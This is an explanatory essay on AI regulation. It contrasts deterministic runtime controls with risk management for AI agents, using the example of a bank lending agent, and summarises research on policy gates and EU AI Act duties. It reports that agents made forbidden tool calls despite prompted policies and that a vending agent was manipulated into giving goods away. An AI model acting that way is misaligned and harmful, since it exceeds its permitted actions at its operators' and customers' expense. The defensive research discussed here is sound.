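# Whether AI regulations require runtime guarantees or only risk management

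## What a rule can require of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as databases, email or payment systems, with little human involvement. Because an agent can move money or change records, lawmakers and financial supervisors have to decide what to require of the firms that run one. They can require a runtime guarantee, which is a control that blocks a forbidden action every time while the system is in use. Or they can accept risk management, under which the firm looks for what might go wrong and keeps the risk acceptably low. The European Union's AI Act, China's measures on generative AI, the frameworks of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and older rules for trading, payments and banking take different approaches, and several combine the two. On a first reading, the general AI laws rely mostly on risk management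 with a few compulsory mechanisms, while some of the financial rules set hard limits.

A bank's AI lending agent might chat with a customer who wants a loan, score the application and, if the score is high enough, pay out up to 5,000 euros without asking an employee. It could mislead the customer about the interest rate, turn down people who should get the loan, or send 50,000 euros instead of 5,000. Legislators can address these dangers with different kinds of rules, but no single kind suits all of them.

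### Three kinds of requirement

Writers on regulation used to distinguish two kinds of rule, those that prescribe a technology or behaviour and those that prescribe a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) added a third kind and classified all three by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes: planning, acting or output.

A rule aimed at the acting stage creates a mechanism-level requirement, which is a legal duty to have a specified control, such as a limit, log, stop function or second approval. For the lending agent, the rule might require the bank's payment system to refuse any transfer above 5,000 euros that the agent requests. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation, though their term covers prescribed steps as well as equipment.

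A rule aimed at output creates an outcome-level requirement, which is a legal duty to reach a result, such as an error rate below a threshold, by whatever means the firm chooses. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the idea back to the Code of Hammurabi. Here the rule might require that the agent wrongly reject no more than one qualified applicant in a hundred. The bank may meet that limit by using a better model, using more data or having staff reread every rejection.

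The third kind, the management-based requirement, is aimed at planning. It is a legal duty to run a process for finding, reducing and documenting risks, without a fixed control or result. The bank would have to list the ways the agent could harm customers, decide what to do about each, keep records, and review the list whenever the agent changes.

Calling everything other than a hard control "outcome-level risk management" merges a duty to manage risk with a duty to achieve an outcome. A company can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a bank analyses its agent carefully, documents everything, and still wrongly rejects three qualified applicants in a hundred. It has met the management duty but broken the outcome duty. A careless competitor that happened to choose a good model could meet the outcome duty while breaking the management duty.

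Real statutes show how far apart the two can lie. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must draw up a plan to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. The Act sets no reduction target that an individual firm must meet, and it does not even oblige firms to carry out their own plans. (Many did so anyway: in one survey about 80% of facilities reported acting on at least some of what they had found.)

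### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

A second distinction, which doesn't depend on the law, is between deterministic controls and probabilistic mitigations. A deterministic control is a check outside the model that always gives the same decision for the same inputs, such as a line of code that compares the requested amount with a limit of 5,000. A probabilistic mitigation makes bad behaviour rarer without excluding it. Examples include training, a prompt telling the agent to stay under the limit, and a learned filter, which is a second model trained on examples to recognise harmful messages. A filter with frozen settings may well give the same decision on an identical message, but nobody can say beforehand which new wordings it will miss.

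Engineers build some agent controls into the model's reasoning and others outside it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that the language model reason about the rules before it acts, and contrasts this with an earlier policy engine by Jackson, in which deterministic code outside the agent's reasoning enforces them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates permission to use a resource from control over what the agent then does with it. For example, an agent may have access to the customer database, while a further check masks personal data before any record reaches the language model. Any of these would arguably satisfy a statute that required only "a control on the agent's actions".

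So the legal kind of a requirement does not settle how reliable the control is. All the combinations are possible:

| Kind of requirement | With a deterministic control | With a probabilistic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism-level | The payment system must refuse transfers above 5,000 euros | The bank must run a learned filter over every chat reply |
| Outcome-level | No payment may ever exceed 5,000 euros | At most one qualified applicant in a hundred may receive a wrongful rejection |
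| Management-based | The bank's own risk plan settles on a payment cap | The bank's own risk plan settles on better prompts and more training |

A law can require a specific mechanism without requiring a guarantee. If it mandates a learned filter, the bank complies by running the filter, even though some harmful replies will get past it. A ban on any payment above the cap specifies no mechanism, but it leaves the bank little real choice of one. Suppose that, after training and prompting, the agent attempts an excessive payment only once in 100,000 applications. At a million applications a year, that is still about ten breaches. The bank might have a year without breaches, but it could not guarantee one without a check outside the model that every payment has to pass.

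### When each kind of rule works

Coglianese and Lazer observe that the type of rule matters because regulators have to pay for research, monitoring and enforcement. The choice depends mainly on how expensive it is to measure the result and how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and from year to year. If measurement is cheap, an outcome rule lets each firm find its own least expensive way to comply. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can afford to work out a good mechanism and prescribe it. If neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules, because firms know far more about their own processes than any inspector could.

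They add in a footnote that regulators can apply this test separately to the parts of a problem, which is necessary for the lending agent. The size of a payment is about the easiest thing for a bank to measure, and a cap means the same at every bank, so either a mechanism or an outcome rule would work. Wrongful rejections are harder to measure. An applicant whom the agent turns down never gets the chance to repay, so nobody directly observes whether the rejection was a mistake, and the one-in-a-hundred duty depends on an estimate. The management-based approach is most useful for the chat, which can go wrong in more ways than a regulator could list.

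Firms may not do the planning honestly. Coglianese and Lazer model the decision in two steps. Planning costs the firm C, and carrying out the plan then brings it a net payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only after planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on its expectation, E(M). Without regulation, a firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. If planning looks unprofitable but M would turn out positive, the regulator only needs to require planning, because the firm will then carry out the plan out of self-interest. The Massachusetts Act is based on this theory. If M is negative, the regulator must require the firm to carry out the plan as well. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most often want neither to plan nor to carry out a plan.

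In their worked example, the prospect of being forced to act can make a firm better off not planning. A 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving makes planning worth $100,000 to the firm. If there is also a 10% chance that planning uncovers a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected payoff falls to minus $100,000. A bank that suspects its scoring model treats some group unfairly is in much the same position if removing the unfairness would be expensive and writing it down would oblige the bank to act.

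The clearest evidence of this comes from food safety. In the late 1990s US regulators began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each step of production and set their own limits at the critical points. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations in 44 of them, and in 42 the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet Salmonella in the sampled meat fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Even so, the figures make it hard to infer much about safety from a firm's paperwork, whether good or bad.

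The department added limits for E. coli and Salmonella to the planning duty, so one regime contained two kinds of requirement. A federal appeals court later held that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, partly because they measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. A bank that licenses its scoring model from a vendor might well make a similar complaint about a limit on the model's error rate.

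Outcome rules have a different weakness, because firms can aim to satisfy the measurement rather than achieve the outcome. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. Official monitoring did not expose the evasion. It was discovered after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Coglianese and Nash describe an earlier case in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, in which the Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines over their emissions in 1998 and the makers agreed to pay $83 million.

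Firms can also miss the purpose of an outcome rule without cheating. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Adults struggled to open them too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A bank using the lending agent could similarly hold down its rate of wrongful rejections by approving nearly everybody, including customers who won't be able to repay, or by discouraging doubtful applicants in the chat before they formally apply. Coglianese concludes that outcome rules need much closer monitoring than their admirers tend to assume, not that regulators should give them up.

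### Leashes and bright lines

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation of AI. They use "guardrail" to mean any rule that fixes a design or a result in advance, which covers both mechanism-level and outcome-level requirements, whereas engineers often use the word for a technical check on a model. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for such rules, and that regulators who try to write them will often target the wrong thing. For example, a model barred from using racial variables may still learn to discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may hinder developers who are trying to detect this. They prefer a "leash", which requires the firm to plan, test, monitor and correct under human oversight. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a related case for continuous evaluation, arguing that nobody can predict at certification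 what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet.

Their position is less absolute than the title suggests. They would still expect an AI-assisted car brake to pass the standard brake test, because its task is narrow and well defined. They also accept that a rule might prescribe a fixed response when a user asks a chatbot how to commit self-harm. The lending agent's payout step looks much more like the brake than open-ended conversation, so their argument gives no strong reason to leave the payment cap to the bank's discretion.

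For the rest of the agent's work, the most serious objection is that firms will turn a duty to manage risk into paperwork. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues were not responding to Coglianese and Crum in their 2025 essay, *Against AI Half Measures*, but they criticise much the same tools. They call audits, assessments and certifications necessary beginnings, but say industry has routinely used such procedures to dilute data and consumer protection law into a "managerial box-checking exercise" that leaves the public with an illusion of protection. They want lawmakers to draw substantive lines, including outright bans on the most dangerous systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that practitioners frequently criticise rules that add to the compliance burden without a corresponding effect. In The Regulatory Review's *How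 to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger answer the fear that a bright line will soon be outdated by saying that legislators can change a rule once they know better.

Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms may treat compliance as paperwork and simply "go through the motions." They write that regulators or third parties will have to audit the firms. The experience of the food plants suggests that this requirement is hard to meet.

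A leash also depends on human oversight, and it is uncertain whether people can oversee agents well. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. In one of Coglianese and Crum's own examples, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the human whose job was to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. A bank employee who nominally oversees thousands of automated loans a day may not do much better. These problems don't make fixed rules workable for the chat, where nobody knows what the rules should specify. But they do weaken the case for relying on human vigilance alone where a simple check could work, as it could for the payout.

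### Three questions for any regime

Legislators' labels for their rules are a poor guide to what the rules require, so it helps to ask the same three questions of every text. Does it specify a control, a result or a process? Must that requirement be met every time, or is some rate of failure tolerated? Who checks compliance, and with what evidence?

A rule can require a mechanism without settling whether that mechanism must work every time. A filter and a payment cap are both mechanisms that a rule can make compulsory, but only the cap can work every time. The law may also leave the required reliability unspecified, in which case the bank, or later a court, decides how much failure is too much.

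Similar-looking duties differ most on the third point. To check the payment cap, an examiner can look at the code and try to send 5,001 euros. To check the rejection rate, the examiner needs a fair sample of applications and an agreed meaning of "qualified". To check the management duty, the examiner has to read the bank's own analysis and know enough about lending agents to notice what is missing. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors continuously present in every meat plant it oversaw. According to Coglianese and Lazer, they could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not whether the plan was any good.

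## How a deterministic control on an agent works

A bank can enforce the payment cap outside the model because language models don't move money themselves. When the lending agent decides to pay out a loan, its model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its fields. Ordinary software then reads the request and carries it out. A deterministic control runs after the model writes the request and before the software carries it out.

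### One payout, step by step

Suppose the agent has approved a loan of 4,800 euros. The model proposes a call to the payment tool with the amount, the customer's account number and the application number. The control program, which engineers often call a gate, intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system and checks it against the bank's written rules. The amount must not exceed 5,000 euros. The account must match the one on the loan agreement. The record of earlier steps must show a completed identity check for the same application and no earlier payout.

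If the call satisfies every rule, the gate forwards it. If the amount is 50,000 euros, the gate refuses and returns the reason to the model, which can then try something else. If the customer changed the account number yesterday, a rule might send the payout to an employee for review. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a control for company agents that settles conflicts between such rules by a fixed priority. A refusal overrides a review and a review overrides an approval, whichever rule comes first in the file. The control sends any action that no rule covers to a person.

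Whatever the outcome, the gate writes a log entry. In VeriWeave Govern, the entry contains the rules that applied, the reasons, the evidence and a fingerprint of the rule set in force at the time. It also contains a code computed from the entry and the previous entry's code, so if someone later changes one entry, it no longer matches the entries that follow. Someone with full control of the log could still recompute all the codes, so the bank needs to keep a recent code outside the log.

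The gate also needs facts that don't come from the model. It should read the account number from the bank's records, not from the agent's summary of the conversation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on a simulated airline service desk. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with a gate that looked up the actual booking, and in at most one of 16 without gates.

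The bank must also decide what happens when the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, which is reasonable in an experiment, where a bug in the gate should not count against the agent. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, treat blocking the call as the only acceptable default wherever a regulator requires a guarantee. A payment cap that stops working during a software fault does not guarantee that payments stay under the limit.

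### Complete mediation

The gate is useless if the agent can reach the money another way. Complete mediation means that every action passes through the control. The idea goes back to the reference monitor, a concept from 1972 US Air Force work on computer security. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some of them were malicious. Its advisers proposed a mechanism that would check every access to data or programs against a list of permissions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

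The advisers saw little value in the alternative of hiring experts to break in and then repairing whatever flaws they found. If the experts failed to break in, the Air Force would still not know whether the system was secure.

A second path to the money for the lending agent might be a refund tool, a batch payment file, or the ability to write and run code that contacts the payment system directly. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses whether to call the control, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing through it. Only enforced compliance gives a verifiable guarantee. Even then, they describe enforced compliance as an assumption about how the organisation has built its systems, which an agent that can run code might violate.

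Putting the cap inside the payment system is probably the easiest way to get complete mediation, because the cap then applies to every request, whatever its route. Pre-trade limits on orders work on a similar principle. Reddy and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from a test in online retail, where the tools already blocked most forbidden operations. Adding more gates didn't help, with 37 successes in 64 runs compared with 40 without them. But a payment system usually has no record of whether the agent checked the customer's identity first, so the bank still needs a control that has access to the agent's earlier steps.

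### Rules about the path

Kaptein and colleagues argue that many violations arise from a sequence of actions rather than from any single action. Reading a customer database and emailing an outside address are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the database and then sends the email may be leaking data. They compare the usual ways of controlling agents on this basis. Applied to the lending agent, the comparison looks roughly like this.

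| Mechanism | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tell the agent to check identity before paying | The model may ignore or misread the instruction |
| Access control | Give the agent the payment tool but not the payroll system | It permits the payment whether or not an identity check came first |
| Content filter | Stop a message that contains an identity number | It does not know which records the agent read earlier |
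| Human approval | Have an employee confirm an unusual payout | Employees may face too many requests and too little context |
| Path-based rule | Refuse any payout without an earlier identity check for the same application | It depends on what the system has recorded |

Putting the policy in an agent's prompt greatly reduces forbidden calls but does not eliminate them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports tests in which an agent without the policy in its prompt made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to elicit them. With the policy in its prompt, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 still made such calls in 14.77% of episodes of a familiar kind and 13.16% of unfamiliar ones. A filter trained to stop such calls lowered the rates to 8.22% and 7.89%.

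Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as something a control can invoke, since a rule must still decide which payouts go to an employee for approval and what the employee sees. The same applies to a stop function like the one Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

They express every rule, which they call a policy, as a function:

π_j(A, P_i, s∗, Σ) → [0, 1]

The letter j identifies the rule, for example "no payout without an identity check". The function takes four inputs:

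- A is the agent's identity, including whatever the bank has registered about it, such as its purpose, its owner and its risk class.
- P_i is the partial path, meaning the i steps that the agent has completed so far. Each step has a type, an input and an output.
- s∗ is the proposed action. It has a type and an input, such as "payment, 4,800 euros", but no output yet because it hasn't happened.
- Σ is the organisational state, a record that all the bank's agents share. It could include the total that they have paid out today.

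The result is the probability that carrying out s∗ would violate rule j. Access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of s∗. Prompting doesn't qualify, because it changes what the model is likely to propose without evaluating the proposal.

The function is deterministic because the same four inputs always produce the same probability, so an auditor can recompute it later. The probability can still be wrong. A formula that predicts a 70% chance of rain whenever the air pressure is at a certain level is deterministic, but its forecasts may be poor. Kaptein and colleagues accept that nobody yet has enough labelled records of agent behaviour to check whether 70% of actions scored 0.7 are violations.

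The gate combines the rules by computing the probability of at least one violation as v = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2)…(1 − π_n), where π_i is the estimated probability that rule i is violated. This formula is correct only if the violations are statistically independent, and violations of rules about the same payout often won't be. Small probabilities also add up across many rules. If 20 rules each return 0.05, v is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, so the gate might block a payout even though every rule returned a low probability of violation.

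The organisation then chooses the values of v at which the gate allows, pauses or blocks an action. The stated aim is to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a "risk budget" B. So a deterministic program can also be used for risk management. A bank has a guarantee if a rule returns 1 for any payment above 5,000 euros and the gate always blocks at 1. But if the rule returns 0.3 and the bank tolerates 0.3, the bank is only accepting residual risk in a consistent way. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be simple thresholds that return 0 or 1.

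The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. At least two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's example implementation. That product treats the scores as signs of severity, not measured probabilities.

### Systems that researchers have tested

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a small language for writing deterministic controls. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. One example rule pauses a money transfer to anyone outside the user's family until the user confirms it. They tested the language on agents including a household robot, which they gave instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop.

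The remaining systems worked on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, where the agent has to follow a written company policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions. It checks a tool call while the model is producing it, and has the model try again if the call would break a rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent write a plan first. A proof program checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor then checks each call as the agent works. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn the written policy into rules, and removes defective rules before a gate enforces them.

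| System and test | Violations without and with the control | Task completion without and with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household robot | Up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard; 0% | 58.6%; 54.3% of safe tasks |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6%; 0% | 71.8%; 75.2% |
| He and colleagues, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% of tasks; 0% | 52%; 88%, counting only tasks without a violation |
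| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% of calls that change data; 2.6% | Higher when the agent had to succeed in two to four repeated trials |

A result of zero violations depends partly on how violations are counted. He and colleagues count violations of the same rules that their monitor enforces, so a monitor that works properly is bound to score 100%. Yu and colleagues scored their gate against a separately written set of rules, and violations remained in 3 of 116 calls for the airline and 40 of 582 for the shop. A bank whose coded rules differ slightly from the policy it had in mind should probably expect results closer to these. Results also depend heavily on which rules a system can express and who writes them. When He and colleagues ran AgentSpec on their own tasks, the share without a violation ranged from 46.5% to 93%, depending on the model and the test.

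More surprisingly, task completion often rose. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of their airline agent's failures were silent: the tool accepted a forbidden change and nothing reported an error. A refusal gives the agent a chance to find a permitted route. With four gates, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. But in one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed every time.

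A deterministic control can also be wrong every time. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly, but another, for baggage, was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the shop rules that a language model had drafted. In one case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer before any action into a rule that also blocked the lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could get past that step.

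A deterministic control does not necessarily judge cases better than a language model. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues first tested a deterministic control, VeriWeave Govern, on 60,000 synthetic cases, and it allowed nothing that it should have stopped or sent for review. But the correct answers in that test followed the same logic as the control. They then tested it on 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, which two people had labelled independently, agreeing on every one. The control matched their labels in 80% of cases, while Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched them in 97%. In all 30 of its errors, the control sent a case for review that the people would have allowed.

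Gemma didn't wrongly allow anything either. But only 70 of the 150 cases called for a refusal or a review, and no errors in 70 cases is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of about 4%. The bank can read the code of a simple payment cap and know which amounts it will refuse. That is a better reason to use a deterministic control for the payout than any claim that it is more accurate.

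### What a rule cannot express

The cap prevents a payout of 50,000 euros, but not 1,000 wrongly approved loans of 4,900 euros each, which pass every check and cost the bank 4.9 million euros if nobody repays.

The bank could use the shared record Σ to add a daily limit of 500,000 euros across all its agents. The gate would then allow only 102 such loans a day, which limits how fast the bank can lose money. But it would also block good loans, because the rule doesn't distinguish them from bad ones.

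A rule can describe some patterns that span many actions. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to one destination. Each looks normal, but together they suggest that somebody is splitting a large payment to avoid a reporting threshold. A program with access to the transfer history can recognise the pattern and refuse the next transfer.

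Fairness is harder because, as Marín and Chaudhary point out, each decision may look correct on its own while the decisions as a whole discriminate against a group. They propose a statistical test that compares each group with everyone else. Suppose the agent approves 240 of 400 applicants from one district (60%) and 1,088 of 1,600 from elsewhere (68%). The pooled approval rate is 66.4%, so the difference has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The eight-point gap is therefore about three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly once in 400 times.

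The bank would have good reason to investigate, but the test can't show which of the 160 rejections in the district were wrong, or whether any were, since incomes there may be lower. A gate has to decide on one application at a time, and the test doesn't identify a particular application for it to refuse. Marín and Chaudhary have implemented their approach in software but leave its empirical evaluation to later work.

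Reddy and colleagues limit these controls to rules that a program can decide from the current records and the proposed call, which excludes policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement. The bank could replace "lend only to people who can afford it" with "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income", and a gate could enforce that without exception. The guarantee would cover the ratio but not affordability, because the rule would refuse some people who would have repaid and allow loans to some who won't.

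A gate that can only refuse actions can't make an agent perform one. If a bank must send the customer a copy of the contract after the payout, refusing other actions won't get it sent. He et al. handle such duties by checking that every successful path through the agent's plan includes the required step, and by checking again at the end for any duties still unmet.

### Whether proof can go further

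Some researchers want guarantees that cover much more than a payment cap. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It would combine a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, the proof would cover every case the model includes. This matters for agents because they may take different steps each time they do the same task.

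The SOTERIA system does this on a small scale. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight has the agent look up the reservation, confirm that the customer booked within the past 24 hours, and cancel. The plan omits a check, required by the airline's policy, that the passenger hasn't already flown. Because the plan is a formal object with defined steps and branches, the proof program finds the omission before the agent calls any tools. In one set of trials, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the permitted number of retries when the agent could build them from smaller plans that had already passed, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write each plan from scratch.

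Plan verification alone did not provide the guarantee. In the airline tests, agents working from verified plans without the monitor still committed 10 to 24 violations, depending on the model and set-up. Some of the plans had not fully passed verification, and an agent can depart from a plan that has passed. Violations fell to zero only when the monitor checked every call.

The main objection to the wider programme is that a proof does not cover whatever its model of the world leaves out. He and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their proofs assume that each tool matches its formal description. For a payout, the description can be short: the payment system moves the stated amount to the stated account, once. A proof about the decision to lend would need a model of whether the payslip is genuine and whether the applicant will keep the job, and a mathematical definition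 of fair treatment.

An incomplete specification still seems useful. The bank can prove that no payout exceeds the cap and manage the remaining risks in other ways. But that proof is much weaker than a guarantee that the agent is safe, and even small specifications are hard to complete. He et al. needed only 24 to 41 formulas for each of their three tests, and went through the airline and shop policies clause by clause. They still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they audited the results.

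## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

Most technical duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as credit scoring or recruitment, and certain safety-related components of products. The lending agent is high-risk because it assesses whether people are creditworthy. Systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from this classification, but not if they profile individuals, and scoring a loan applicant almost certainly counts as profiling.

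*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agent to the EU rules that apply to them. In its table, an accounting agent that reads invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness, so its power to send money does not affect the classification.

Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own lending agent is both. A bank that uses an off-the-shelf general-purpose agent to judge loan applications also becomes a provider under Article 25, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

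None of the high-risk duties apply to the lending agent yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended text.

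Some other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category, so the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models cover them. The Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which matter for a chat that sells loans. Since 2 August 2026, the agent must also tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. Beyond this, the Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

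### Acceptable risk and appropriate accuracy

Article 9 sets the central duty for high-risk systems, which is to manage risk. The provider must run a continuing process to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and revise the analysis using data from actual use. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the duty concerns how likely harm is.

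The measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or what level of risk is acceptable. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to accompany Article 9, gives the judgement to the provider. The provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two banks with identical agents could therefore accept different levels of risk and both comply, as long as each could defend its criteria.

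Article 9 does, however, limit the provider's choice of measures by setting an order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and then inform and, where appropriate, train the people who use the system. In some cases this order favours a deterministic control. Suppose the agent's database tool can open any customer's file, so that the agent might reveal one customer's debts to another. That is a risk to privacy, which is a fundamental right, and the bank can eliminate it by having the tool return only the records of the customer in the conversation. It would be hard to argue that a prompt telling the agent to be discreet is the best feasible design. But Article 9 requires "elimination or reduction", so the bank doesn't have to eliminate every risk that it could.

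Article 9 supports the payment cap less strongly, because sending 50,000 euros instead of 5,000 mainly harms the bank. CEN and CENELEC exclude risks that organisations face, and their draft covers property damage only where it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A payout to a stranger's account is different because it could leave a customer owing money they never received. The Act does count serious harm to property as a "serious incident" that providers must report, but a clear duty to cap the agent's payments would have to come from financial regulation.

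Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before it goes into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. This is close to an open acknowledgement that some failures are tolerable. The provider chooses the threshold, but has to set it in advance and can't change it after seeing the results. If 60,000 qualified people apply to a bank for loans in a year, a 1% threshold permits 600 wrongful rejections and a 3% threshold permits 1,800. Either might be defensible under Article 9. The number of test cases the bank needs to support either figure is a statistical question.

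An AI system that passes a test in one setting may still fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees discounts when they asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. A vending machine isn't a high-risk system, but a lending agent that performs well with a bank's testers could fail in the same way with customers who have a reason to manipulate it.

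Article 15 adds requirements for how high-risk systems perform, but sets no numerical thresholds. The systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but doesn't require them. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an outside examiner can check the system against that figure, even though the provider chose it.

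Accuracy is a better measure of the credit score than of the agent as a whole. The bank can compare scores with later repayments, at least for the people who received loans. It is less clear how to define accuracy for a long conversation in which the agent answers questions, requests documents and corrects an application. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are all poor proxies for whether an agent performs its tasks reliably. They think robustness comes closest but remains difficult to achieve in practice.

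### Logs, a stop button and a second person

The Act prescribes some mechanisms. For example, Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider can't substitute better training or a commitment to keep notes.

Article 12 requires the system to log events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The degree of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 12 also lists minimum contents for the log, including the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. It contains no such list for credit scoring, so the bank has no express duty to log every tool call.

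The draft logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also largely leaves this decision to the provider. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system functioned, so that the provider or an authority can verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. Its definition of an event is broad enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, such as an identity check that the agent skips. If the bank's own risk analysis treats a payout without an identity check as a hazard, a log that omits identity checks would be hard to call sufficient. A careful bank would therefore probably log most tool calls.

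Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Where harm is irreversible, the draft standard would extend this period until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A log kept for only six months would be little help to an applicant who discovers two years later that the agent misread a payslip.

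Article 14 requires human oversight. Providers must supply the system in a form that lets the deployer's oversight staff understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. All of these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore argue that a simple scoring tool needs no stop button if an employee reads its output before acting, but that argument is much less convincing for an agent that pays out money.

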